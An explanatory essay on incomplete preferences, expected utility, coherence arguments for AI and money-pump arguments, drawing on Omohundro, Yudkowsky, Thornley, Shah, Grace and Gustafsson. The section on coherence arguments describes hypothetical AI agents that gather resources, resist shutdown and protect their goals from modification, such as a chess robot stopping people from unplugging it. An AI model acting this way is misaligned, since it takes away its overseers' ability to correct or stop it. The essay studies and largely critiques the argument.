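Two functions may not be enough when there are too many blocks to list. One example is the agent that can have any combination of safety and money but compares only equally safe options. With just two functions, each would have to put all the options at one level of safety above or below all those at any other level. For each level, at least one function would also have to give more money a higher number. One function would then need uncountably many separate intervals of numbers, which is impossible for the same reason that the lexicographic order has no utility function. Three functions are enough, though: the amount of safety, its negative, and the amount of money. The first two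 disagree whenever the options aren't equally safe.

### What happens with lotteries

Now suppose the agent may face a lottery over offers from both blocks. We assume that it ranks lotteries within each block by expected utility, and we ask which further preferences follow from transitivity and Independence. The answer is the smallest relation that contains the within-block preferences and satisfies both conditions. In this relation, L ≽ M exactly when:

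1. every block has the same total probability in L as in M; and
2. within each block, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility is at least as high in L as in M.

To see that these preferences follow, suppose that L and M both give a 60% chance of a one-week offer and a 40% chance of a two-week offer, and that L has the higher expected utility within each block. We first replace the one-week part of M with the one from L. The agent weakly prefers the new part on its own, so by Independence it weakly prefers the new lottery to M. Replacing the two-week part as well gives L, which the agent weakly prefers to the intermediate lottery for the same reason. By transitivity, L ≽ M.

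The relation defined by the two conditions is transitive and matches the original preferences within each block. It also satisfies Independence, because mixing L and M with a third lottery adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison and shrinks the differences between them by a common factor. So transitivity and Independence don't require the agent to have any preference outside this relation.

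The totals must be equal because each block's zero point is arbitrary. If we add 10 to every utility in the one-week block, a lottery with a 60% chance of that block gains 6 and a lottery with a 50% chance gains 5. We could reverse a comparison between the two just by moving the zero. When the totals are equal, both lotteries gain the same amount.

This agent therefore cannot compare two lotteries that give the blocks different probabilities, however small the difference. For example, one lottery might be a coin flip between the two offers without a bonus, while another gives a 51% chance of one week and $10,000 and a 49% chance of two weeks and $10,000. The second lottery guarantees the largest bonus, but the agent weakly prefers neither, because the second gives the one-week block one percentage point more probability. The agent also violates the Archimedean axiom for lotteries. It strictly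 prefers the better of two one-week offers, but if even a tiny chance of a two-week offer is mixed into the better one, it can no longer compare them. If we extend same-number utilitarianism to uncertain outcomes in this minimal way, it can compare two policies only if they give every population size exactly the same probability.

We might try to rank the 51% lottery above the coin flip by adding a rule: if L is at least as good as M within each block, then L ≽ M, even when the blocks have different probabilities. But this rule is inconsistent with Independence and transitivity. Consider two pairs of lotteries:

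| | One week, no bonus | One week, $10,000 | Two weeks, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| M₁ | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| L₂ | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| M₂ | 0% | 90% | 10% |

L₁ and M₁ offer the same thing within each block, so by the rule the agent is indifferent between them, and likewise between L₂ and M₂. By Independence and transitivity, it must then be indifferent between an equal mixture of L₁ and L₂ and an equal mixture of M₁ and M₂. Both mixtures give a 50% chance of two weeks without a bonus. But the first gives a 5% chance of one week with $10,000 and the second gives a 45% chance, so the agent already strictly prefers the second, which contradicts the indifference that the rule implies.

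### How the stacked functions add preferences

The functions f and g represent the agent's preferences over sure options, but their expected values rank lotteries that the smallest relation leaves unranked. One example is the comparison between one week without a bonus, for certain, and a lottery that gives a 70% chance of one week with a $10,000 bonus and a 30% chance of two weeks without a bonus.

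- The certain offer has an f of 0 and a g of 2.
- The lottery has an expected f of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 and an expected g of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1.

Both functions give the lottery a higher expected value than the sure option, although the lottery moves 30% of the probability to the other block. The resulting preference for the lottery depends on how far apart we stacked the blocks. If we add 5 instead of 2 to the upper block in each function, the lottery's expected g is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, compared with 5 for the sure option, and the preference disappears. Both ways of stacking represent the same preferences among sure options.

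Stacking the blocks further apart doesn't remove all the extra preferences. Suppose two lotteries each give a 50% chance of a one-week offer and a 50% chance of a two-week offer. The first pays $10,000 only with the one-week offer, and the second pays it only with the two-week offer. Both lotteries have an expected value of 1.5 under both f and g, so the functions imply that the agent is indifferent. The smallest relation has a gap here, since the first lottery is better in one block and worse in the other. The indifference arises only because we squeezed both blocks into ranges of the same length. If we had squeezed the two-week block into the range from 0 to 0.5, both functions would favor the first lottery.

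We can represent the smallest relation exactly with four functions. The first is 1 for every one-week offer and 0 for every two-week offer, and the second is its negative, so these two rank a pair of lotteries the same way only when both lotteries give the same chance of a one-week offer. The third is u₁ for one-week offers and 0 for two-week offers, and the fourth is u₂ for two-week offers and 0 for one-week offers.

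### Filling in the missing comparisons

Several authors have looked for a single utility function that extends preferences of this kind to every pair of options. In *Toy model piece #1*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) wanted to build a person's utility function from what he calls partial preferences. One example, "the more people smile, the better the world is", compares only worlds that are alike in every other respect. The worlds therefore form separate chains, one for each way the rest of the world could be.

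Armstrong spaces the worlds in each chain evenly and centers the chain on zero. A chain of four worlds, A < B < C < D, gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three, X < Y < Z, gets −2, 0 and 2. This makes D better than Z, although the partial preference doesn't compare them. A commenter then added two worlds that each differ from X only in the position of a single atom and rank slightly below it. The second chain now has five worlds with utilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so Z ranks above D even though neither world has changed.

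Another commenter imagined one chain of worlds in which everyone's basic needs are met and another of worlds in extreme poverty. Armstrong's method gives both chains the same average. Armstrong replied that a further preference should rank poverty as worse, and that the tiny differences between the copies of X belong in a separate preference with a very low weight. Both replies seem reasonable, but they add information that the original chains don't contain.

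Armstrong later marked this version as obsolete. *Toy model piece #4* defines differences in utility only within a chain, but it still rescales each chain separately, so each step counts for less in a longer chain. For example, if the preference is for more people, an idyllic village might have room for thousands and an interstellar civilization for vastly more. One extra person would then count for far more in the village than in the civilization.

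A statistical method fills in comparisons by least squares. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) start with a graph whose lines connect compared options, each labeled with the strength of the preference. They look for scores whose differences come as close as possible to these numbers. Suppose someone prefers film A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and A to C by only 1. The best scores are 1, 0 and −1, which give differences of 1, 1 and 2. This leaves an inconsistency of 1 on each line around the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

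In general, the method splits the original numbers into three parts, a split called the Hodge decomposition. The gradient part comes from the scores, the curl part contains inconsistencies around triangles like this one, and the harmonic part contains inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. If the curl and harmonic parts are large, no set of scores describes the preferences well.

Suppose the same person prefers film D to E by 4 but compares neither with A, B or C. Scores of 2 and −2 fit perfectly, and so do 102 and 98. Jiang and colleagues write that the scores are unique up to one added constant, so every solution gives the same ranking, but this holds only if comparisons link all the options. *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (2015) proves that, once the sum of the scores is fixed, the solution is unique if and only if all the options are linked.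 When they aren't, the data don't determine the difference between scores in separate parts of the graph, as *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) explains. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) treats each part as an independent ranking problem.

To get a definite answer, Jiang and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared scores. With several blocks, this centers each one on zero, as Armstrong does, and ranks the films D, A, B, C, E. The method assumes that a strength of 1 means the same thing in every block. But comparisons within blocks don't determine how scores in one block relate to scores in another, as their own example of a market shows. If people trade every pair of goods at consistent rates, we can work out a price for each good, up to a choice of currency. If the goods fall into two groups that nobody trades for each other, we can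 multiply all the prices in one group by ten without contradicting any trade.

For film ratings this is rarely a problem. In the data Netflix released for a competition, viewers left more than 99% of the possible ratings blank, but almost every pair of films had at least one viewer who rated both. A missing comparison there is missing data, which a later viewer could supply. The same least-squares method has a different meaning when the agent has no preference to report. The question also matters for reward models, because developers often train them on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

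*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* applies the Hodge decomposition to the preferences of a single agent. If the agent compares no options, every option gets a score of 0, so every missing comparison becomes indifference.

The same work considers another method, which looks for the complete rankings that require adding or removing the fewest comparisons. If there are no comparisons to begin with, every ranking is equally close, so five options have 120 solutions. If we consider only the direction of each preference, not its strength, the five films have ten solutions, one for each way of interleaving the order A, B, C with the order D, E. The preferences on which all ten agree are exactly the ones we started with. The two stacked orders, A, B, C, D, E and D, E, A, B, C, are enough to recover them.

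An agent could fill in the missing comparisons itself by forming new preferences. Suppose the agent with the job offers becomes indifferent between one week with $5,000 and two weeks without a bonus. This aligns the zero points of the two utility scales and joins the blocks, so every one-week offer with less than $5,000 now ranks below every two-week offer. But one week with $10,000 and two weeks with $4,000 remain unranked, because nothing yet fixes how the units compare. Suppose the agent becomes indifferent between these two as well, and that utility within each block is proportional to the bonus. Then an extra $1,000 with two weeks of leave is worth as much as an extra $1,250 with one. Independence and transitivity settle every remaining comparison, including those between lotteries. Each further block would need two more indifferences.

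## What do coherence arguments claim, and which theorems do they rest on?

According to coherence arguments, capable AI agents will act as though they maximize expected utility, so their preferences won't have gaps.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought such arguments into AI safety. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will converge on the rational agent of economic theory. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he explained that it doesn't matter whether a system starts out as a neural network or a theorem-prover, because self-improvement tends to remove any weakness that could cost the system resources. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In full, it runs:

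1. Unless an agent acts as though it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will act as though they maximize expected utility.
4. Agents that maximize expected utility tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.
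5. So sufficiently capable AI agents will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples. In one, someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

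Another example uses preferences of the kind Allais described. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person gets nothing if they lose a coin flip. If they win, they get the prize selected by a switch, which is a certain $1 million at A or a 90% chance of $5 million at B. The switch starts at A. Before the flip, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If they win the flip, they prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back, so they have spent two pennies to end up with the prize they would have had by leaving it alone.

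The case for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a system that is easy to exploit is less competent. Bales (2023) sets out this reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* but rejects the argument as a whole. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if the choices of a machine far more capable than us are circular only in ways that are very hard to detect, we won't detect them either, so the machine will still look coherent to us.

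For the fourth premise, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that cares only about winning at chess. It can't win games once unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it, and nothing in its utility function counts against harming them. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argues that almost all systems that approximate rational economic behavior will also protect their utility functions from modification, and that there is a similar drive to acquire resources.

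### What the cited theorems assume

People who make coherence arguments cite several results in support of the first premise.

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion | Concerns dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence | The agent acts as though it maximizes expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results are complete and transitive, and satisfy further axioms such as the sure-thing principle | The agent acts as though it has probabilities as well as utilities, and maximizes expected utility | No |
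| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella", are complete and transitive, and satisfy further axioms | As for Savage, with less precise probabilities and utilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent buys and sells bets at prices that match its degrees of belief | If its beliefs violate the laws of probability, someone can sell it bets that together lose for certain | Yes |
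| Cox | Degrees of belief are numbers that combine in consistent ways | We can rescale them into probabilities | No |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Every outcome already has a utility | Undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

The first three have completeness among their axioms, and none of them implies that an agent with a gap will lose anything.

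Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Suppose an agent gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance. It will trade an apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because it values the bet at 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 apples. It then loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. Correcting its probabilities would prevent this loss but wouldn't help it decide between an egg and an album.

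### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky calls Wald's theorem "the real argument" for expected utility, though he says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Abraham Wald, a statistician, proved it in the 1940s. A small case shows the idea. Suppose an agent is going out, doesn't know whether it will rain, and has these utilities:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 5 |
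| Raincoat | 2 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

Flipping a coin between taking the umbrella and taking neither gives an average of 3 in the rain and 7.5 in the sun, which beats the raincoat in both. So the raincoat is a dominated choice. It also never has the highest expected utility, because the umbrella is best if the chance of rain is at least 5/11, and taking neither is best if it is at most 5/11.

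The theorem generalizes this. When there are finitely many states and basic options, and the agent can randomize between options, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every state positive probability.

We can sketch the proof by describing each policy as a list of its expected utilities, one for each state. Let S be the set of all lists the agent can achieve. Because the agent can randomize, S is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. Let x be the list for an undominated policy, and let Q be the set of all lists that are higher than x in every state. Q is also convex. Q and S share no members, because any shared member would dominate x.

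By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can separate two convex sets that have no members in common. In other words, there are weights p₁, …, pₙ, not all zero, such that

p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ ≥ p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ for every q in Q and every s in S.

No weight can be negative, because raising the matching entry of q far enough would then break the inequality. So we can rescale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Since Q contains lists as close to x as we like, the inequality still holds with x in place of q. The policy therefore has at least as high an expected utility as any other.

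Some of the weights in this argument may be zero, but with finitely many basic options we can choose them all to be positive. Conversely, if a policy maximizes expected utility with positive weights, no policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would have a higher expected utility.

The theorem assumes completeness in its setup. Each entry in the table is a single number, so the agent can rank any two outcomes. The theorem derives probabilities from the absence of dominated strategies but takes the utilities as given.

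If the outcomes include the collector's egg and album, one number per outcome can't represent the collector's preferences. We could use two entries per state, one for each of the two functions that represent those preferences. The same proof then assigns a weight to every entry, so an undominated policy still maximizes some weighted sum. But another undominated policy may require different weights, and the collector may have no preference between the two, so the weights describe a policy the collector could follow rather than the collector's preferences.

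### Is there a coherence theorem?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first premise. Some of the cited results don't concern dominated strategies, some constrain only beliefs, and the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments come closer to supporting it. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, and the argument for completeness depends on how the agent makes its later choices.

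Bales adds that the argument for Continuity doesn't involve a guaranteed loss. An agent that puts safety lexicographically ahead of money will pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however small. This may be unwise, but the agent gets something it values for its penny.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that every theorem has conditions and that a short description needn't list them all. He gave a simple theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching between any two situations, and no cycle of switches makes it pay a positive total. Then if it would pay to switch from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to switch from C back to A, because otherwise the three switches would form a money pump. This theorem derives a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps, but it too assumes completeness, since the agent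 has a price for every switch, and its conclusion is much weaker than expected-utility maximization.

Part of the dispute is about what to call a coherence theorem. *Coherence theorems*, an article on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, also uses the term for results that map consistent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Cox qualify in this sense. Yudkowsky describes his own examples as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Thornley and Shah largely agree about what the theorems prove. Whatever we call them, the theorems give no reason to expect that an agent with gaps in its preferences will pursue dominated strategies.

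### A toy theorem about final states

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the AI safety researchers Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps. The agent always knows its current state and exactly where each action leads, and it cares only about the state it ends up in. Its policy specifies what it does in every state at every step. They prove that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values that makes all final states equally good. The result involves no trades and no axioms about lotteries.

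For example, a robot can move between a kitchen, an office and a garage, and its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it could go to the office but doesn't, so for the policy to be optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the office. The reverse must also hold, because the robot stays in the office when it starts there. The same reasoning applies to the garage, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms have the same value. A policy of always going to the kitchen, by contrast, is optimal if the kitchen has the highest value.

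The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state at any earlier step is the highest value among the states that the agent can reach next, and an optimal policy always moves to one of the highest-valued states. Suppose the agent can reach both A and B from each of two states at the same step, and it picks A from one and B from the other. Then A and B must have equal values, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. Likewise, if the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, all three must have equal values.

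If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if the agent values them all equally. If they don't, the final states fall into groups that the agent's choices rank without cycles. If we number the groups in that order and use the numbers as values, the policy is optimal. Where the agent never faces a choice between two groups, we can put them in either order, much as we could stack the blocks in the last section either way.

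This result answers the common objection that nobody will try to money-pump an AI, since ordinary choices are enough to reveal the inconsistency. It also extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If such an agent chooses inconsistently between two states, their values must be close but need not be equal. But the result doesn't cover uncertainty, so it can't establish that an agent maximizes *expected* utility. The proof no longer works if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

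The theorem also assumes that each final state has a single value. Suppose the collector makes just one choice, and the options depend on what they start with:

- With the egg, they can keep it or swap it for the album.
- With the album, they can keep it or swap it for the egg and a dollar.
- With the egg and a dollar, they can keep both or give up the dollar.

The collector always keeps what they have. For this to be optimal, the egg must be worth at least as much as the album, the album at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar at least as much as the egg. All three must therefore have the same value, and the theorem puts the policy in the same class as the robot's. But the collector prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, and never turns down anything they prefer to what they have. Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence concerns the preferences that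 choices reveal, whatever other preferences the agent has. Here, the revealed preferences leave out the collector's only strict preference.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Wentworth and Lorell's result depends on the agent valuing only the final state. If the agent can also value what happens along the way, every policy is optimal for some values, because we can give each step the policy takes a reward large enough to outweigh everything else.

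Shah argued in 2018 that the conclusion of coherence arguments is empty, because any policy maximizes the expected value of some utility function over complete histories. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the expected value of a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does exactly what its policy prescribes and 0 to every other history. Even people who show Allais's pattern can maximize expected utility, if winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed prize counts as a worse outcome than winning nothing when no prize was guaranteed. The behavior of an agent with incomplete preferences also maximizes some function over histories, although that function doesn't represent its preferences.

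So the third step of the argument doesn't rule out any behavior, and the fourth premise doesn't hold for utility functions in general. The chess robot resists being unplugged because its utility depends on future wins. Another robot might assign utility 1 to histories in which it plays its programmed moves and stops when someone reaches for the plug, and 0 to all others. It would maximize expected utility by letting people switch it off. Bales therefore includes a separate premise, called Informativeness, that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

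The first premise has a similar problem. If it concerns only behavior, and utility can depend on the whole history, then it is trivial, because every agent acts as though it maximizes expected utility. If it concerns preferences over a fixed set of outcomes, it is not trivial, but the theorems support it only for agents whose preferences are complete.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior could be coherent, but argues that we should ask whether the behavior fits the agent's actual preferences. In one example, an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing that you'll use the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership whose extra classes you can't attend. The program might value exactly this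 series of purchases. But if it wants you to have more money and is weighing money inconsistently, it has a reason to change itself, its builders have a reason to change it, and more consistent programs may outcompete it.

Grace expects such changes to be small. If an agent will neither clearly accept nor clearly refuse to trade any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen for a red ball, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less and pursues its original aims more effectively. Grace describes this agent as indifferent, but a lack of preference that persists across a range of exchange rates is a preferential gap. The example therefore assumes that gaps are wasteful enough for the agent to remove them.

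The pressure toward coherence may also be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for this pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to make fixing it a priority, want to become coherent to avoid them, and be able to alter its own preferences. Grace notes that people still show Allais's pattern after hundreds of thousands of years.

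Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects that we don't know what it means for a real system to have the relevant kind of preferences. Grace suggests that preferences are roughly whatever tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across many circumstances. But this defines preferences by behavior, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video-game character, who dies when they run out. Health points are related to health, and we can prove theorems about them, but they won't help anyone design an artificial liver.

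Grace's best argument for treating preferences as separate from behavior is an example with two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit and talk, while the couple in the second can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument, so internal conflict can matter even when it makes no visible difference yet. But we understand the example because we already know how to find out what people want, and we would need a comparable method for an AI system.

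Shah agrees with Grace that an agent with weak or conflicting goals may come to pursue them more consistently. He objects to the earlier step from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has goals", which no coherence argument establishes.

### Restrictions that would give the conclusion content

Limiting what the utility function can depend on allows behavior to conflict with it. If utility depends only on the final state, twitching is optimal only when the robot could not reach a better final state by doing something else.

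Assuming that utility is additive over time can also rule out some behavior. Suppose an agent pays $50 a day to travel from San Francisco to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco. If its utility can depend on its whole history, it may enjoy the tour itself. But suppose its utility is a sum of daily scores that depend only on the city it is in, plus a term that increases with the money it has left. If the cities score a, b and c, one round trip adds a + b + c and costs $150. Going to the highest-scoring city and staying there for the same three days adds at least as much and costs at most $50, so the tour isn't optimal for any choice of scores.

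This works only if the scores come from the same function every day. Otherwise, Berkeley could score highest on Monday and San Jose on Tuesday, and the tour might be optimal. The function also can't assign positive value to traveling itself.

A sum of this kind gives the fourth premise some support. If an agent scores an hour of running higher than an hour switched off, every extra hour of running raises its total, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown, other things being equal.

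Neither restriction follows from any coherence argument. The agent filling the water tank satisfied all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when outcomes were entire histories, although its goal was not additive over time. Many reasonable goals also depend on more than the final state. In one of Ngo's examples, a writer wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one time can't establish whether the writer has succeeded, because records can be lost or falsified.

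A reader's comment on *A simple toy coherence theorem* grants that a maximizer with a suitably restricted utility function is more likely to be dangerous, but asks why we should expect a superintelligent AI to have such a function. Training might produce one, because rewarding an agent for its results tends to eliminate policies that go in circles. Shah finds such arguments plausible, but they rest on facts about how people build AI systems.

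## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

To show that someone can exploit an agent's preferential gaps, we need a money pump that targets them. Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997, and Gustafsson (2022) builds on it in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

### Two trades and a lost dollar

Suppose the collector owns the egg and knows that a dealer will make two offers:

1. Swap the egg for the album. If the collector declines, the dealer leaves.
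2. Swap the album back for the egg, for a fee of $1.

A is the egg, A− is the egg with a dollar less, and B is the album. The collector strictly prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

At the second offer, the collector holds B and could trade it for A−. They prefer neither to the other, so they might accept or decline. At the first offer, they can keep A or trade it for B and then face the choice between B and A−. They don't prefer A to B, so their preferences don't rule out the first trade. Accepting both offers is a dominated strategy, because they end up with A− when they could have kept A.

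But the collector's preferences don't require them to accept both trades. They could keep the egg, or take the album and stop there, and lose nothing. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to accept every step. This one is non-forcing because rationality permits the losing path but doesn't require it. If the collector settles each choice by tossing a coin, they lose the dollar one time in four. Just as often, the dealer ends up with the egg instead of the album and collects no fee, so Gustafsson considers this a poor way to exploit anyone.

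An agent can be willing to make either trade without being willing to make both. So the dealer can't always lead it around the loop, even if the agent doesn't object to swapping two things it has no preference between.

### A pump that forces every step

An agent with cyclic preferences is more vulnerable to exploitation. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. To keep their sugar intake down, they prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three.

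If a seller simply led them around the circle, as in Yudkowsky's pizza example, foresight would save them. They would see the last trade coming and stop at three lumps. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works even on people who look ahead, in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). The coffee drinker starts with one lump and knows that the seller will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as they accept one:

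1. Pay a penny to keep the one-lump cup.
2. Swap it for a two-lump cup.
3. Swap it for a three-lump cup.

We can work out what the coffee drinker will do by backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and taking it into account at earlier ones. At the third offer they would take three lumps, since they prefer three to one. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between two lumps and three, and they would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump with a penny less and two lumps. They prefer one lump to two by enough to give up a penny, so their preferences require them to pay for the cup they were already holding.

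Backward induction usually assumes that people would keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice, which is questionable. This money pump doesn't need that assumption, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley argues that an agent with preference gaps can avoid every money pump for completeness by never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Under this policy, a collector who swaps the egg for the album won't buy the egg back for a dollar, because they would then have A− after turning down A. Following the policy doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't prefer A− to the album.

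Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance what offers it will get.
- It can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If it strictly preferred A to both, it would foresee this and take A. So if it goes on, at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A. The policy could make the agent act against a preference only if it ruled out one option, say B, because A ≻ B, while the agent strictly preferred B to C. But then A ≻ C by transitivity, so the agent would have strictly preferred A to both and taken it at the start. The policy therefore never makes the agent act against a preference in this choice.

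The argument extends to any series with finitely many outcomes. Since strict preference is transitive, there is at least one outcome to which the agent strictly prefers no other. If the agent plans for such an outcome at the start and keeps to the plan, it never has to pass up anything it strictly prefers to it, because every option it meets later was already available at the start.

Planning in this way also prevents a loss that the policy, read literally, allows. Suppose the dealer will swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If the collector declines the first offer, they are left with the plain egg, and the policy allows this because they hadn't yet turned down anything better. Declining is a dominated strategy, though not a money pump, since the collector pays nothing. A collector who plans ahead would aim for either the album or the egg plus a dollar.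 Sami Petersen has worked out a choice rule along these lines.

If outcomes also depend on chance, the agent needs to compare whole plans. Suppose the collector gives up the egg for a gamble and loses. Every remaining option may now be worse than the egg, and the policy would then forbid them all. But if the agent's preferences satisfy Independence, it can still choose a plan such that no other plan is strictly better, and follow it without acting against a preference. If it strictly preferred some later option to the planned one, substituting that option would have made a strictly better plan at the start.

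### When offers come as a surprise

Suppose the collector swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, but the dealer then offers to sell the egg back for a dollar. The policy still requires the collector to decline.

Surprise offers can't bring the policy into conflict with the agent's preferences as long as the agent can always keep what it has. Suppose it holds B, has never turned down anything it strictly prefers to B, and is unexpectedly offered C. If it strictly prefers C to B, the policy lets it accept. The policy would forbid this only if the agent had turned down something it strictly prefers to C, but by transitivity it would also strictly prefer that option to B, which contradicts the assumption. If it doesn't strictly prefer C to B, it can keep B. In both cases, it still hasn't turned down anything it strictly prefers to what it now holds.

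The policy can fail when the agent unexpectedly loses what it was holding. Suppose the album burns, and the collector must choose between buying the egg back for a dollar and having nothing. Both are worse than having kept the egg. But someone who gave up the egg because they preferred the album would have been just as unlucky. Gustafsson doesn't count such losses against anyone's preferences, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational.

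Unexpected offers do more damage when an agent's strict preferences aren't transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it might take C. If it is then unexpectedly offered B for C and A for B, at a penny each, it will want to accept both trades and will end up with A and two pennies less. Thornley's policy would prevent this only by making the agent refuse to trade C for B, even though it prefers B.

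If the agent knew about all the offers, it would take A. It would even pay a penny for A, since it would expect to pay two pennies for A later if it took C. Yet if taking C led to no further offers, it might take C. So the agent would sometimes pay to avoid having more options. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but points out that the agent never settles for an outcome when it could have had one it strictly prefers. He now also doubts that we should assume AI agents will know their offers in advance. Without that assumption, we have more reason to expect their strict preferences to be transitive, though not to expect their preferences to become complete.

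### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that rational collectors would avoid the two-offer pump, but thinks they would do so by refusing the first trade. He argues that accepting both trades is irrational, because the collector knowingly pays for something they could have kept. If the collector's preferences and beliefs are rational, at least one of the two choices must then be irrational. The second isn't, because by then the collector can no longer get the egg without a fee, and only the options still available should matter. So the first choice is irrational, and since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, it is irrational even if the collector goes on to keep the album.

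As a general precaution, an agent that can keep X should not trade it for a choice between Y and a worse version of X, unless the agent prefers Y to X.

With this principle, Gustafsson can build a forcing pump. Suppose the collector's gap survives a loss of up to $2 on either side. They own the egg, and the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as they accept one:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
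2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the collector has a gap between the egg and the album with $1 less, so they might choose either. Declining the third offer could then leave them with the album and $1 less, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to the album. By the precaution principle, they accept the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the album and the egg with $2 less. The collector has a gap between these as well, so they might pay the $2. Declining the first offer could then leave them with the egg and $2 less, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg with $1 less. So they pay $1 to keep an egg they already owned.

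Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dealer.

A collector who follows Thornley's policy loses nothing here. They decline the first offer, and then the second because it is worse than the first. They can accept the album at the third offer. If they decline it, they also decline the fourth, which is worse than the third, and keep the egg.

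### Should forgone options matter?

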